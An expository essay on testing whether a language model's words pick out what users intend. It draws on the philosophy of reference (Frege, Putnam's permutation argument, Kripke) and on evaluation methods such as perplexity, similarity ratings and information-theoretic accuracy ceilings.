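# Testing whether a language model's words denote what we intend

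## What a word denotes and what a language model stores about it

A language model is a computer program trained to predict text. People use these programs to answer questions, label records and write reports, and they take the programs' words in their ordinary sense. If a model marks some entries in a city's tree survey "elm", the parks department takes those trees to be elms. A semantic test checks whether the department is right to do so by comparing what a word picks out for the model with what its users mean it to pick out. The work draws on two fields that developed separately. Philosophers of language worked out what it is for a word to pick something out, and computer scientists built the programs, whose inner workings are long lists of numbers.

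### Denotation, extension and sense

A word's denotation is what it picks out. A name denotes an object, as "Venus" denotes a planet. A general word such as "elm" denotes its extension, the set of all the things it applies to. This set includes elms that nobody has ever seen, but not beeches or even photographs of elms, which matters when a test consists of photographs. An extension is an idealization, because a set either contains a thing or does not, while ordinary usage is looser. For example, people may disagree over whether a felled trunk still counts as an elm. Anyone who writes down an extension for a test has to decide such cases or set them aside.

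Two expressions can share a denotation and still differ in meaning. The German logician Gottlob Frege used the example of "the evening star" and "the morning star", which both denote Venus. "The evening star is the morning star" was an astronomical discovery, while "the evening star is the evening star" is uninformative. Denotation alone can't explain this difference, because it is the same for both expressions. Frege therefore distinguished an expression's reference, the object it denotes, from its sense, the way it presents that object. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) recounts Frege's comparison with someone looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the reference, the image inside the telescope is the sense, which other observers can share, and the image on the viewer's retina belongs to that viewer alone.

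The same distinction applies to general words. A botanist may identify elms by their fruit and a geneticist by their DNA, and if both do it well they pick out the same trees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015), Rudolf Carnap later made the idea more exact by defining a word's intension as a function that gives its extension in every possible world, including the actual one. Suppose that every elm in a city carries a numbered tag and no other tree does. Within the city, "elm" and "tagged tree" then have the same extension, so a test that uses only city trees cannot distinguish them, although their extensions differ once untagged elms outside the city are included. On Frege's view, an expression such as "the present king of France" can also have a sense but no denotation, which leaves a test of denotation with nothing to check against.

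### How a model turns words into numbers

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens, the model then assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole text of T tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". After "the cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" a probability of 0.3 and "floor" 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. During training, the text supplies the right answer. If the next word is "mat", an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "mat" more probable in that position, and it repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To write, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A model's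 fit to text is how well it predicts the next token.

Older language models estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in a collection of texts. This soon became impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten words, and so, as Schüle notes, such models typically looked back over only a few words. Current models are neural networks, which avoid this problem by giving each token a word vector, a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that training adjusts. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so what the network learns from sentences about elms carries over to sentences about beeches, including sentences that never occurred in its training text. This improves prediction, but it is also a reason for caution about denotation, because people use "elm" and "beech" in similar sentences even though no tree is both.

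A word's vector is the same wherever the word occurs. The network passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and at each layer a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's numbers. The resulting list of numbers for a word in its context is called a hidden state. Schüle gives the example of "play", which starts from the same vector in "the children play" and "theatrical play" but ends up with different hidden states, because one takes in information from "children" and the other from "theatrical". In a model that predicts the next word, usually only earlier words affect a word's hidden state, so the words after "play" don't change it. A tester who wants a hidden state that reflects a whole sentence therefore has to read it at the end of the sentence.

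A language model keeps only the numbers that training has adjusted, including the word vectors, from one use to the next. It computes the hidden states anew for each text. Neither the stored numbers nor the hidden states contain a list of elms. Schüle calls a single vector "just a bunch of numbers", and it becomes informative only through its position relative to other vectors. To get a denotation from these numbers, a tester has to add a readout, a procedure that turns the model's internal states or its answers into denotations the tester can compare.

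### Inferential and referential competence

Suppose a dictionary editor has rarely left the city centre. She can define "elm" as a deciduous tree with toothed, lopsided leaves, knows that a wych elm is an elm, and can explain what Dutch elm disease does, but she cannot pick out an elm in a wood. A forester's young son may be able to point to every elm on the path without being able to say anything else about them.

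The philosopher Diego Marconi named the two abilities in 1997. Inferential competence is skill at relating words to other words, as in definition and entailment, and referential competence is skill at relating words to the things they apply to. Marconi, Manenti and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of inferential and referential semantic processing*, match the distinction to tasks that clinicians already use. Naming a thing from its definition and matching words with words are inferential tasks, while naming a picture and choosing the picture that goes with a word are referential ones. They argue that relating a perceived word to other words differs from relating it to a picture, even though a patient has to see or hear a definition too. Although "Is a tree with toothed, lopsided leaves an elm?" sounds like a question about a tree, answering it is an inferential task for a language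 model, because the description and the answer both consist of words.

Brain injuries can damage either referential or inferential competence while largely sparing the other. Marconi and colleagues cite a patient, JB, who named only 45.5% of objects by sight. He chose the picture that matched a word 70% of the time when the wrong pictures resembled the right one, but made no mistakes on two inferential tasks. The opposite pattern is rarer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stroke patient who could do no task that required inferential processing, yet named 23 of 25 common objects. Another patient, DT, named nine pictures out of ten, but when clinicians asked him to point to one of two pictures, he named both and pointed at random. Cases like his led Marconi to divide referential competence further into naming, which goes from thing to word, and application, which goes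 from word to thing, and a test of only one can miss a failure in the other.

It is less clear how much the patients prove about the brain. Marconi and colleagues allow that a failure to name things by sight may come from faulty access from vision to an otherwise intact store of meanings, and the encyclopedia calls the brain-imaging evidence limited and overall inconclusive. But testing a language model does not depend on the brain having two separate systems. If it is possible to define words well and still fail to pick out the cases they apply to, a high score on definitions cannot replace a test of picking out cases, for a person or a model.

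Neither competence is the same as denotation. In a passage that deRosset (2022) reproduces in a course handout, the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still held that "elm" had the same extension when he used it as when anyone else did. Likewise, the dictionary editor's word denotes elms even when she mistakes a beech for one. Whether the same is true of a language model depends on what fixes reference, which philosophers dispute. A sorting test measures the competence in either case.

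### The symbol grounding problem

It is hard to see how a learner who has only words could work out what they refer to. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) illustrates this with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters that the learner cannot read. Someone who already speaks another language might still succeed, with great difficulty, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone with no first language. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's symbols can have a meaning that belongs to the system itself and does not depend on the people who interpret them. Harnad's answer is to connect a basic set of names to things through the senses. A learner who knows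 from experience which features distinguish horses and stripes can take "zebra" to mean a horse with stripes and recognize the first one she sees.

Harnad's argument concerned programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks among these, and even proposed them as the mechanism that might connect names with sensory input, so a language model is not quite the kind of program he had in mind. But a network that receives only text is in much the same position as his learner of Chinese, who has only a Chinese dictionary, although the network has vastly more text than any dictionary holds. Researchers dispute how far the quantity of text and the patterns in it can make up for the lack of contact with things.

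Some current models are trained on images as well as text, so the word "elm" may come with photographs of elms, which gives the model some practice at a referential task. Many commercial chatbots also go through a further round of training, in which people judge the answers and engineers use those judgements to adjust the model. Schüle holds that this human feedback mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representation largely unchanged. He points to earlier GPT models from OpenAI, which showed similar semantic abilities before they received such feedback. This is weak evidence about newer systems, and Schüle notes that others disagree with him. If a developer releases the model from both before and after the feedback, a tester can check this for a given word by running the same test on each version.

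### Predicting, relating and picking out

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, takes over Marconi's distinction for language models and keeps both competences apart from the task for which engineers train the models. That leaves a tester with three questions:

- Does the model predict the text?
- Does it relate words correctly to other words?
- Do its words pick out the intended things?

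Memory can be enough to predict a word. Søgaard's example is a line of Shakespeare with its last word missing, "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou". A reader who has memorized the sonnet will supply "viewest" without thinking about faces or mirrors.

To relate words correctly, a model has to treat "she planted an elm" as implying that she planted a tree, but not that she planted a beech. Søgaard argues that language models must do a good deal of this, because they can memorize only a small fraction of their training text and yet can handle text they have never processed before. Some critics would call this syntax, meaning patterns in the order of word forms, and deny that it is semantics. Søgaard suspects that this disagreement is smaller than it looks and depends partly on how one defines "syntax". It matters little for testing, since a tester can check whether the model gets the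 entailments right under either definition.

Correct relations among words still leave doubt about what the words denote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument for this by the linguist Barbara Partee. A rule such as "no bachelor is married" excludes every assignment of denotations on which "bachelor" and "married" apply to the same person, but no number of such rules narrows the assignments down to the one that speakers intend. Søgaard therefore counts any evaluation on text alone as a test of relations among words. Finding out whether "elm" picks out elms for a model requires comparing the model's answers with trees that a botanist has identified.

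## What fit to text shows and what it leaves open

Developers judge a language model first by how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. Researchers who study word vectors also check whether the vectors match people's ratings of similarity and complete analogies correctly. These measures are easy to use because they require only text and people's judgements about words. A good score is evidence that a model has learned a great deal about how people use words, but a model could score well even if some of its words denoted the wrong things.

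### Perplexity

The standard measure of fit to text is perplexity. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T)^(−1/T)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the whole text has a probability of 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Training reduces the logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which is the average of −log P over the tokens. In base 2, the three tokens have losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2², or 4. Perplexities are only comparable between models that split text into tokens in the same way, because otherwise the same text can have a different number of tokens for each model.

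Perplexity averages over every token, so a mistake about a few words hardly affects it. For example, a report of 1,000 tokens might include ten that are the names of trees. One model gives the right name a probability of 0.9 each time. Another doesn't use the context to distinguish elms from beeches and gives the right name only 0.5, but it predicts every other token as well as the first. If the first model has a perplexity of 10, the second has one of about 10.06. A parks department would care that the second model confuses the trees, but a developer who compared the two perplexities could easily overlook it.

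The "right name" here is also just the name in the report. If the surveyor recorded a beech as "elm", the model scores better by predicting "elm". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, so it reflects facts about the trees only to the extent that people recorded them correctly.

### Similarity ratings and analogies

To test word vectors against similarity ratings, researchers ask people to rate pairs of words, for example from 0 to 10. They then compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors in each pair:

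cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers rank the pairs by rating and again by cosine, then compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Suppose people rank elm–beech first, then elm–leaf, elm–ladder and elm–tax, and the ranking by cosine is the same except that the first two are swapped. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

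This measure is weakest at distinguishing words with similar meanings, which is where a semantic test most needs to be strong. If someone swapped the vectors for "elm" and "beech", the cosine between them would stay the same, and their cosines with other words would barely change, because both vectors lie close to the same neighbours. People also interpret "similar" differently when they rate pairs of words. "Cup" and "coffee" are associated, but a cup is not like coffee. If the ratings mix likeness with association, vectors score higher for capturing either.

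An analogy test uses questions such as "Which city is to Italy as Paris is to France?" The tester takes the vector for "Paris", subtracts the one for "France", adds the one for "Italy", and looks for the word with the nearest vector. If that word is "Rome", the model passes. The usual procedure excludes the three words in the question, since the nearest vector often belongs to one of them. A model that passes many such items has learned a fairly regular relation between the names of countries and the names of their capitals. But the calculation uses only word vectors, so it cannot establish that "Rome" denotes the city.

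### The permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued that no body of true sentences, however large, would settle what the words in them denote. In the simplest version of his argument, a world contains three objects, 1, 2 and 3. "Rex" denotes 1, "Tom" denotes 3, "dog" applies to 1 and 2, and "cat" applies to 3. We then replace 1 with 3, 2 with 1 and 3 with 2 simultaneously in the denotation of every word.

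| Word | Intended denotation | Denotation after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rex | 1 | 3 |
| Tom | 3 | 2 |
| dog | {1, 2} | {3, 1} |
| cat | {3} | {2} |

"Rex is a dog" was true because object 1 was in the set {1, 2}, and it is still true because object 3 is in {3, 1}. "Tom is a dog" is still false because object 2 is not in {3, 1}. "No dog is a cat" and "there are exactly two dogs" are also still true.

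The same holds for any number of objects. A permutation sends each object to exactly one object and leaves none out, so a name's new denotation belongs to a word's new set exactly when its old denotation belonged to the old set. Verbs follow the same rule. If "chases" applied to the pair (1, 3), making "Rex chases Tom" true, it now applies to (3, 2), the new denotations of "Rex" and "Tom", so the sentence is still true. Longer sentences built from simple ones with "not", "and" and "every" also keep their truth values.

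A model's loss depends only on the tokens in the text and the probabilities the model gives them. The permutation changes neither, so the loss is the same under both interpretations, however much text there is and however well the model predicts it. A low loss is therefore no evidence against the odd denotations, although this argument doesn't show that the model's words have them.

The change has to cover the whole vocabulary. If only "dog" shifts to {1, 3} and the names keep their referents, "Tom is a dog" becomes true and the text no longer fits. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, doubt that anyone could construct an example of Putnam's kind by changing a single word. Text can therefore reveal an isolated error about one word, but not a systematic shift of every word.

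Someone who can point to the objects can tell the two interpretations apart by asking about object 2, which is a dog under the intended interpretation and a cat under the other. Asking about object 1 reveals nothing, because it is a dog under both. In this small world, establishing that "Rex" denotes 1 and "Tom" denotes 3 is enough to rule out every alternative permutation. Any permutation that leaves those two objects in place must leave object 2 in place as well. With a million unnamed objects, the same two links between words and things would still allow any permutation of the unnamed objects.

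Putnam's 1981 example covers possible worlds as well as the actual one. As Abbott and Hauser report it, in worlds where a cat is on a mat, "cat*" denotes cherries if a cherry is on a tree and cats if not. In all other worlds it denotes quarks. With a matching definition of "mat*", in which trees take the place of cherries, "a cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the same worlds as "a cat is on a mat". So even someone who knew the truth value of every sentence in every possible world, far more than any text contains, could not work out from this alone what "cat" denotes.

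### Replies to the argument

According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, an entry in an online index of philosophy, Putnam thought it absurd that the meaning of "cat" could be so radically indeterminate, and he blamed this result on metaphysical realism, the view he was attacking. Metaphysical realists hold that the world is the way it is independently of what anyone thinks, so even a theory that passed every possible test might be false. Putnam replied that a suitable choice of denotations would always make such a theory true.

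An obvious objection is that causation, and not just the truth of sentences, connects words with things. Cats cause people to say "cat", and cherries usually don't. Putnam replied that "a word denotes what causes people to use it" is just one more sentence, and a permutation can reinterpret "causes" along with every other word. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought this reply confused two demands. The first is that an interpretation should make a sentence about causes true, which is easy. The second is that the denotations should actually stand in the right causal relation to people's use of the words, which reinterpreting "causes" can't bring about. A person can describe this constraint correctly without being able to prove it to a sceptic who questions every word of the description.

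Lewis preferred a different constraint, on the things that words denote. Most classes of things are arbitrary. His example is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to this object, but it is a poor candidate for what an ordinary word denotes. Other classes follow real similarities in nature. Lewis held that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making what people say true and assigning natural classes to their words. In the world of three objects, {1, 2} contains two dogs and {3, 1} contains a dog and a cat, so his constraint favors the intended interpretation.

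If Lewis is right, most wild reinterpretations are ruled out for a person's words, and perhaps for a model's. His reply helps a tester less with the errors that are likely in practice. Elms and beeches are both natural kinds of tree, so naturalness does not favour one over the other. Many of the words that people want a model to use correctly, such as "street tree" or "overdue invoice", have extensions that depend more on human rules than on similarities in nature. Lewis's constraint allows for such words because naturalness is only one factor, but then how people use the words must mostly determine their extensions.

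Van Fraassen (1997), also in a paper called *Putnam's Paradox*, denies that any theory of natural classes is necessary. He agrees that the argument works against anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language, and he finds it unsurprising that they could never arrive at a single correct translation. But speakers are not in that position with their own language. An English speaker can say that an interpretation is wrong if it doesn't assign the set of cats to "cat". A speaker who cannot describe the things in the world at all cannot describe the rival interpretation either, so no paradox arises.

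Van Fraassen wrote about people, but his distinction also applies well to testing. A tester speaks the language, can state which trees count as elms and can go and look at them, so the permutation argument gives no reason to think the tester's own standard is indeterminate. A network that learns from text alone has only the recordings. So what its training data can establish is a separate question from what a tester can find out about the network.

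### How text makes some readings likelier

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the natural translation, but the word could also mean "food", "let's go hunting" or "undetached rabbit part". Further observation can rule out some of these. If the word meant "food", for example, people would presumably also say it when there was no rabbit in sight.

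Text can provide some evidence about what words denote, without any observation. Suppose a reader suspects that "snark" means fur, and thinks "gavagai" is equally likely to mean a rabbit or a cooked meal. "Snark" should appear in perhaps 90% of the passages that contain "gavagai" if "gavagai" means a rabbit, and in perhaps 10% if it means a meal. If two passages that contain "gavagai" both contain "snark", the odds in favour of "rabbit" are 0.9² to 0.1², or 81 to 1. Language models learn how often words occur together, so their training text can carry evidence about denotation.

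But the evidence can only distinguish readings that predict different texts. An undetached rabbit part is present wherever a rabbit is, and so is fur, so "snark" doesn't help separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part". The permuted interpretation of a whole language also predicts exactly the same text as the intended one, so the text doesn't change the odds between them. A reader needs a reason from outside the text to prefer one. Lewis's naturalness could be a reason to reject a wild permutation, although he concedes that rabbit parts are hardly less natural than rabbits. The odds of 81 to 1 also depend on the initial guess about "snark" and mean very little if that guess was wrong.

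Speakers' beliefs can be hard to separate from what their words mean. If the speakers have only ever seen white rabbits, "gavagai" may mean "white rabbit", or it may mean "rabbit" while the speakers also believe that all rabbits are white. They would write much the same things in either case. Seeing whether they call a brown rabbit "gavagai" might settle the matter, but it may be unclear whether the word already covered brown rabbits or the speakers decided on the spot.

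A small amount of outside information can make a large body of text usable. A reader can't use an encyclopaedia in an undeciphered script, but a short inscription in both that script and a known language might be enough to start translating it, and nearly all the information about the world was already in the encyclopaedia. Similarly, a model trained only on text may have learned many relations that match those between real things, and a tester who finds what some of its words denote may be able to work out what others denote. The permutation argument only rules out getting all the denotations from the text alone.

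### The octopus and two formal results

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment, which *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) summarizes. An octopus listens in on two people talking over an undersea cable. It receives every message but never observes the world the two people share. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot learn what the messages mean, because meaning depends on what speakers intend to communicate and on things outside language.

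The octopus resembles Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary, except that it has more evidence, because it hears people using the language for their own purposes. It could learn which messages tend to follow which, and so make the kind of inference that favoured "rabbit" over "meal". But it has no way to check its starting guesses. Whether this means it learns no meaning at all is partly the earlier dispute over syntax and semantics. The thought experiment is more persuasive about denotation, since nothing the octopus hears would reveal a simultaneous shift in what every word denotes.

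Unlike the octopus, many current systems learn from more than text. Cheng and Cotterell note that human feedback gives the most capable models some information about whether communication has succeeded, which text alone does not contain. This feedback also makes it hard to assess a 2020 forecast that GPT models would level off at or near the highest human ability because their symbols lacked grounding. The strongest models of 2026 show no clear sign of such a plateau, but the forecast was about learning from text alone, and these models had more than text to learn from.

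Will Merrill and colleagues (2021) supported the sceptical side with a mathematical proof. According to Cheng and Cotterell, it shows that for some languages, even a perfect learner with unlimited ungrounded text and an "oracle" that supplies some semantic information cannot work out whether two expressions have the same denotation. In these languages, denotation depends on context, as it does for "the tree outside my window". The proof refutes the claim that unlimited text is always enough, but it does not show that a learner of English would fail for every word, or even for most.

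*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) cites a later paper by Merrill and others whose title states its more hopeful conclusion, *Entailment semantics can be extracted from an ideal language model* (2022). An ideal model here is one that gives every text exactly its true probability. Such a model might reveal entailments if writers avoid repeating themselves. Someone who has written "she planted an elm" has little reason to add "she planted a tree", whereas "she planted a beech" would add information. A low probability for an otherwise sensible continuation could then be a sign that the first sentence already implies it. The method would depend on how people write, and real writers do repeat themselves for emphasis or clarity.

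These results are compatible, because the 2021 paper is about whether two expressions denote the same thing and the 2022 paper is about whether one sentence follows from another. The 2022 result doesn't answer Putnam's argument, because a permutation keeps every sentence's truth value in every situation and therefore keeps every entailment.

### A limit on recovering what a speaker means

Cheng and Cotterell use information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, to ask how often anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning from the utterance alone. What a speaker intends on a particular occasion may differ from what the words conventionally denote. In an example they borrow from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" The word denotes slabs, but the builder means "bring me the slab".

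Write M for the speaker's meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, which covers everything else that the speaker and listener share. The conditional entropy H(M | U) measures in bits how much uncertainty about the meaning remains, on average, after someone has read the utterance. Two equally likely meanings leave one bit. Cheng and Cotterell divide this uncertainty into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

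The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the context is known. The second is the information the context would add to the utterance.

The limit follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects uncertainty with the chance of a wrong guess. Suppose there are K possible meanings and a model's guess is wrong with probability e. Someone who knows the guess could find out the true meaning in two steps. The first step is to ask whether the guess is right, and the answer carries at most h(e) bits, where

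h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the guess is right, nothing remains to be learned. If it is wrong, K − 1 meanings are left, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. This second step is needed only a fraction e of the time, so

H(M | guess) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

The model computes its guess from the utterance, by way of its hidden states. No computation can add information about the meaning that the utterance did not contain, so H(M | U) is at most H(M | guess). Put the two inequalities together, write a for the accuracy 1 − e, and rearrange:

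a ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(a)) / log₂(K − 1)

Since a appears on both sides of the formula, its highest possible value has to be found numerically. With ten possible meanings and one bit of remaining uncertainty, it is about 0.865. A bigger model or more training cannot raise this limit, because the formula does not depend on the model. The same limit applies to a person who reads the utterance and knows nothing about the context.

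The figure of 0.865 is an upper bound, and the best achievable accuracy may be much lower. A reader could reach it if one meaning always had probability 0.865 and the other nine shared the rest equally. If every utterance instead left two equally likely meanings, the uncertainty would still be one bit, but no reader could achieve an accuracy above 0.5.

### Experiments with the limit

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the limit on six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances have one fixed meaning each. The meaning of the other five depends on the context, and without it they give no information about which meaning is intended. The languages differ in how often speakers use each kind of utterance. Cheng and Cotterell trained a small neural network to predict meanings from utterances without the context, and its best accuracy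 was below the limit in all six languages.

In these languages, the ceiling can also be well above the best achievable score. In one of them, speakers use the fixed utterances 60% of the time. A perfect guesser gets all of those right and one in ten of the others, for a score of 0.64, while the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.805. A model that scores well below the ceiling may therefore already have the best possible score.

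For a natural language, they used Mandarin, in which speakers often leave out a pronoun that the listener can supply. "Have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" They used 904,996 short lines from television subtitles, 20.3% of which lacked the pronoun. They trained a small network to predict the intended pronoun, out of twelve possibilities, from the hidden states of six models. Three of the models had learned from text alone and three from images as well.

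The baseline rule was to copy the pronoun if the line contained one and otherwise guess "I". It was right 85% of the time, and the models did not do much better. The paper gives the ceiling as 93% in one place and 94% in another. Copying handles 79.7% of the lines, so the rule got about a quarter of the missing pronouns right, while performance at the ceiling would mean getting about two-thirds or slightly more. The models therefore fell well short of the ceiling on the missing pronouns, which were the difficult part of the task.

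It is less certain that this ceiling limits the models. Cheng and Cotterell describe the utterances as having thirteen possible forms, the twelve pronouns and an omitted pronoun. If they calculated the uncertainty from those forms alone, they left out the other words in the line, which can give hints. For example, a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". A model reads those words, so it could in principle exceed a ceiling that ignores them, though none did in this experiment.

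The other test on natural language used a game in which two people see the same three patches of colour. One describes a target patch, for example as "darkish red", and the other tries to click on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, and tested whether a network could recover the target colour from a model's hidden states for the description alone. They represented colours as points in a space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people, with each axis scaled to run from 0 to 1. At a tolerance of 0.2, a guess counted as correct if it was less than 0.2 from the target. They calculated a ceiling of 0.70, and every model scored below it.

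Fano's inequality needs a finite list of meanings, so Cheng and Cotterell divided the colour space into regions and treated each region as one meaning. Their proof assumes that a guess within the tolerance always falls in the same region as the target. This can fail near a border, where two almost identical shades may lie in different regions. A guess halfway between them is within the tolerance of both but can share a region with only one. If many targets cluster around borders, a good guesser could beat the calculated figure, so 0.70 is their estimate of the ceiling and not a proven limit.

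These ceilings all apply to an utterance without its context, and Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context. A model that reads one subtitle has none of this context, while a model that reads a whole script or a long report has the written part, which can reduce the uncertainty. In the ten-meaning example, if earlier sentences reduced the remaining uncertainty from one bit to half a bit, the ceiling would rise from 0.865 to about 0.94. The model would still lack any context that the text never mentions, such as who was in the room or which patches of colour were on the screen.

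The limit also does not directly affect what a general word denotes. A reader who cannot tell which tree someone means by "that elm" may still know which trees are elms. The limit is mainly useful to testers for designing fair questions. If a question leaves out what a person would need to answer it, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model's words denote the wrong things.

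## What would make a model's word refer to a thing

A botanist can find out how well a language model applies the word "elm" by comparing its answers with real trees. This comparison doesn't show whether the model's "elm" refers to elms at all, which affects how a tester should describe a mistake. If the model labels a beech "elm", the label may be false, may be true because the model's "elm" also covers beeches, or may have no meaning until someone reads it.

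Søgaard sorts the published answers into five positions and adds a sixth, which he prefers.

| Position | Does the model grasp relations among words? | Do its words refer? | What makes them refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No semantics | No | No | – |
| Conceptual role | Yes | No | – |
| Structural match | Yes | Yes | The model's internal organization matches the world's |
| History | Yes | Yes | How speakers have used the words |
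| Feedback | Yes | Only in chatbots | Training on people's responses |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | Structural match and history |

### Conceptual role

A word's conceptual role is the part it plays in reasoning. Logical words are the clearest examples. Someone uses "and" correctly if they infer "the elm is old and tall" from "the elm is old" and "the elm is tall", and infer each of those two sentences from the combined one. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022. As Søgaard reports, they hold that models acquire the relations among words but not reference, and they point out that many meaningful words have no discernible referent. They claim that a word can have a meaning without referring to anything, which doesn't explain how "elm" could refer to elms.

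Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even "and" needs more than the right pattern of inferences to have its meaning. An AND gate is an electronic component that outputs a high voltage only if both its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for true and low for false, the gate follows the rules for "and", but it may only be part of an electrical panel. The pattern also doesn't single out "and", because the same gate computes "or" if high voltage stands for false and low for true. Its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

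A language model's "and" joins English sentences, so it seems to have a better claim to meaning something than the gate does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model's sentences express nothing either. Their objection therefore depends on their separate argument that meaning requires a speaker's intentions.

Conceptual role has a different problem with words such as "water". Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers and lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew the chemistry, people on both planets would have made the same inferences using the word "water", for example that water puts out fires. Putnam held that the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

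Testers can measure conceptual role using text alone, by checking which inferences a model accepts and rejects. Even a perfect score would not show which liquid "water" refers to. It also would not settle the dispute about "and", since both sides can agree on every inference the model makes.

### Structural match

The relations among a model's word vectors may resemble the relations among things in the world, even though the vector for "elm" does not resemble an elm. Elms are more like beeches than like herrings, so the vector for "elm" should be closer to the one for "beech" than to the one for "herring". Søgaard has argued that a good enough match of this kind can give a model's words reference, and he cites experiments that align word vectors with image models and with the vocabularies of other languages.

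How much a match can establish depends on the structure. Suppose a model has vectors for four towns, and the distances between the vectors are proportional to the distances between the towns. If all six distances are different, only one pairing of vectors with towns fits. If the towns lie at the corners of a square, eight pairings fit, so the match cannot determine which vector goes with which town. Elms and beeches raise a similar difficulty because swapping their vectors would barely change the match.

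In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's theory of perception on the grounds that structure is too easy to find. Any four pebbles have the same structure as the four towns if we may choose freely which relation among the pebbles counts as distance. Søgaard answers that the choice isn't free here, because the measure of closeness between vectors is fixed in advance and the relations matched to it have to be recognizable ones, such as distance or being a kind of something. This is a good reply to Newman, but it doesn't help with elms and beeches, where the relations are ordinary.

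A match also runs in both directions, whereas reference does not. A town matches its street map just as the map matches the town, but only the map represents the other. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore requires that a system use the match and that the match directly explain the system's success. For example, a walker who uses a map to get home succeeds because the map's layout matches the streets. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that what counts as the direct explanation depends partly on which explanation we find simplest, and that our preferences shouldn't determine what something represents.

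Søgaard draws from this debate the testable prediction that disrupting the match should severely damage a model's performance if the model relies on it. A tester therefore needs to measure both how closely the structures match and what happens when the match is disrupted. Neither result establishes a link to the things themselves, because the comparison is always with another representation, such as photographs or a database. Søgaard calls reference to such a representation weak and reference to the world itself strong, and he claims evidence only for the weak kind.

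### A word's history in a community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen compare two cases. In one, ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends this sentence to a friend. The trail isn't about anybody, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true.

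The philosopher Saul Kripke explained such cases by a chain of use. Someone gives a person a name, others learn it and pass it on, and Luke's use of the name traces back to Peano. For general words, Putnam added that ordinary speakers defer to experts, so his own "elm" could denote elms even though he could not tell them from beeches.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this reasoning to language models. A model's training text consists of words that people had already used to refer to things. If the model counts as part of their speech community, its "Peano" refers to Peano, however little it has stored about him. Bender and Koller's octopus could not work out what the messages referred to, but on this view a user of a word doesn't have to. Mandelkern and Linzen think a chatbot's ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence that it belongs to the community, though they do not claim to have proved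 it.

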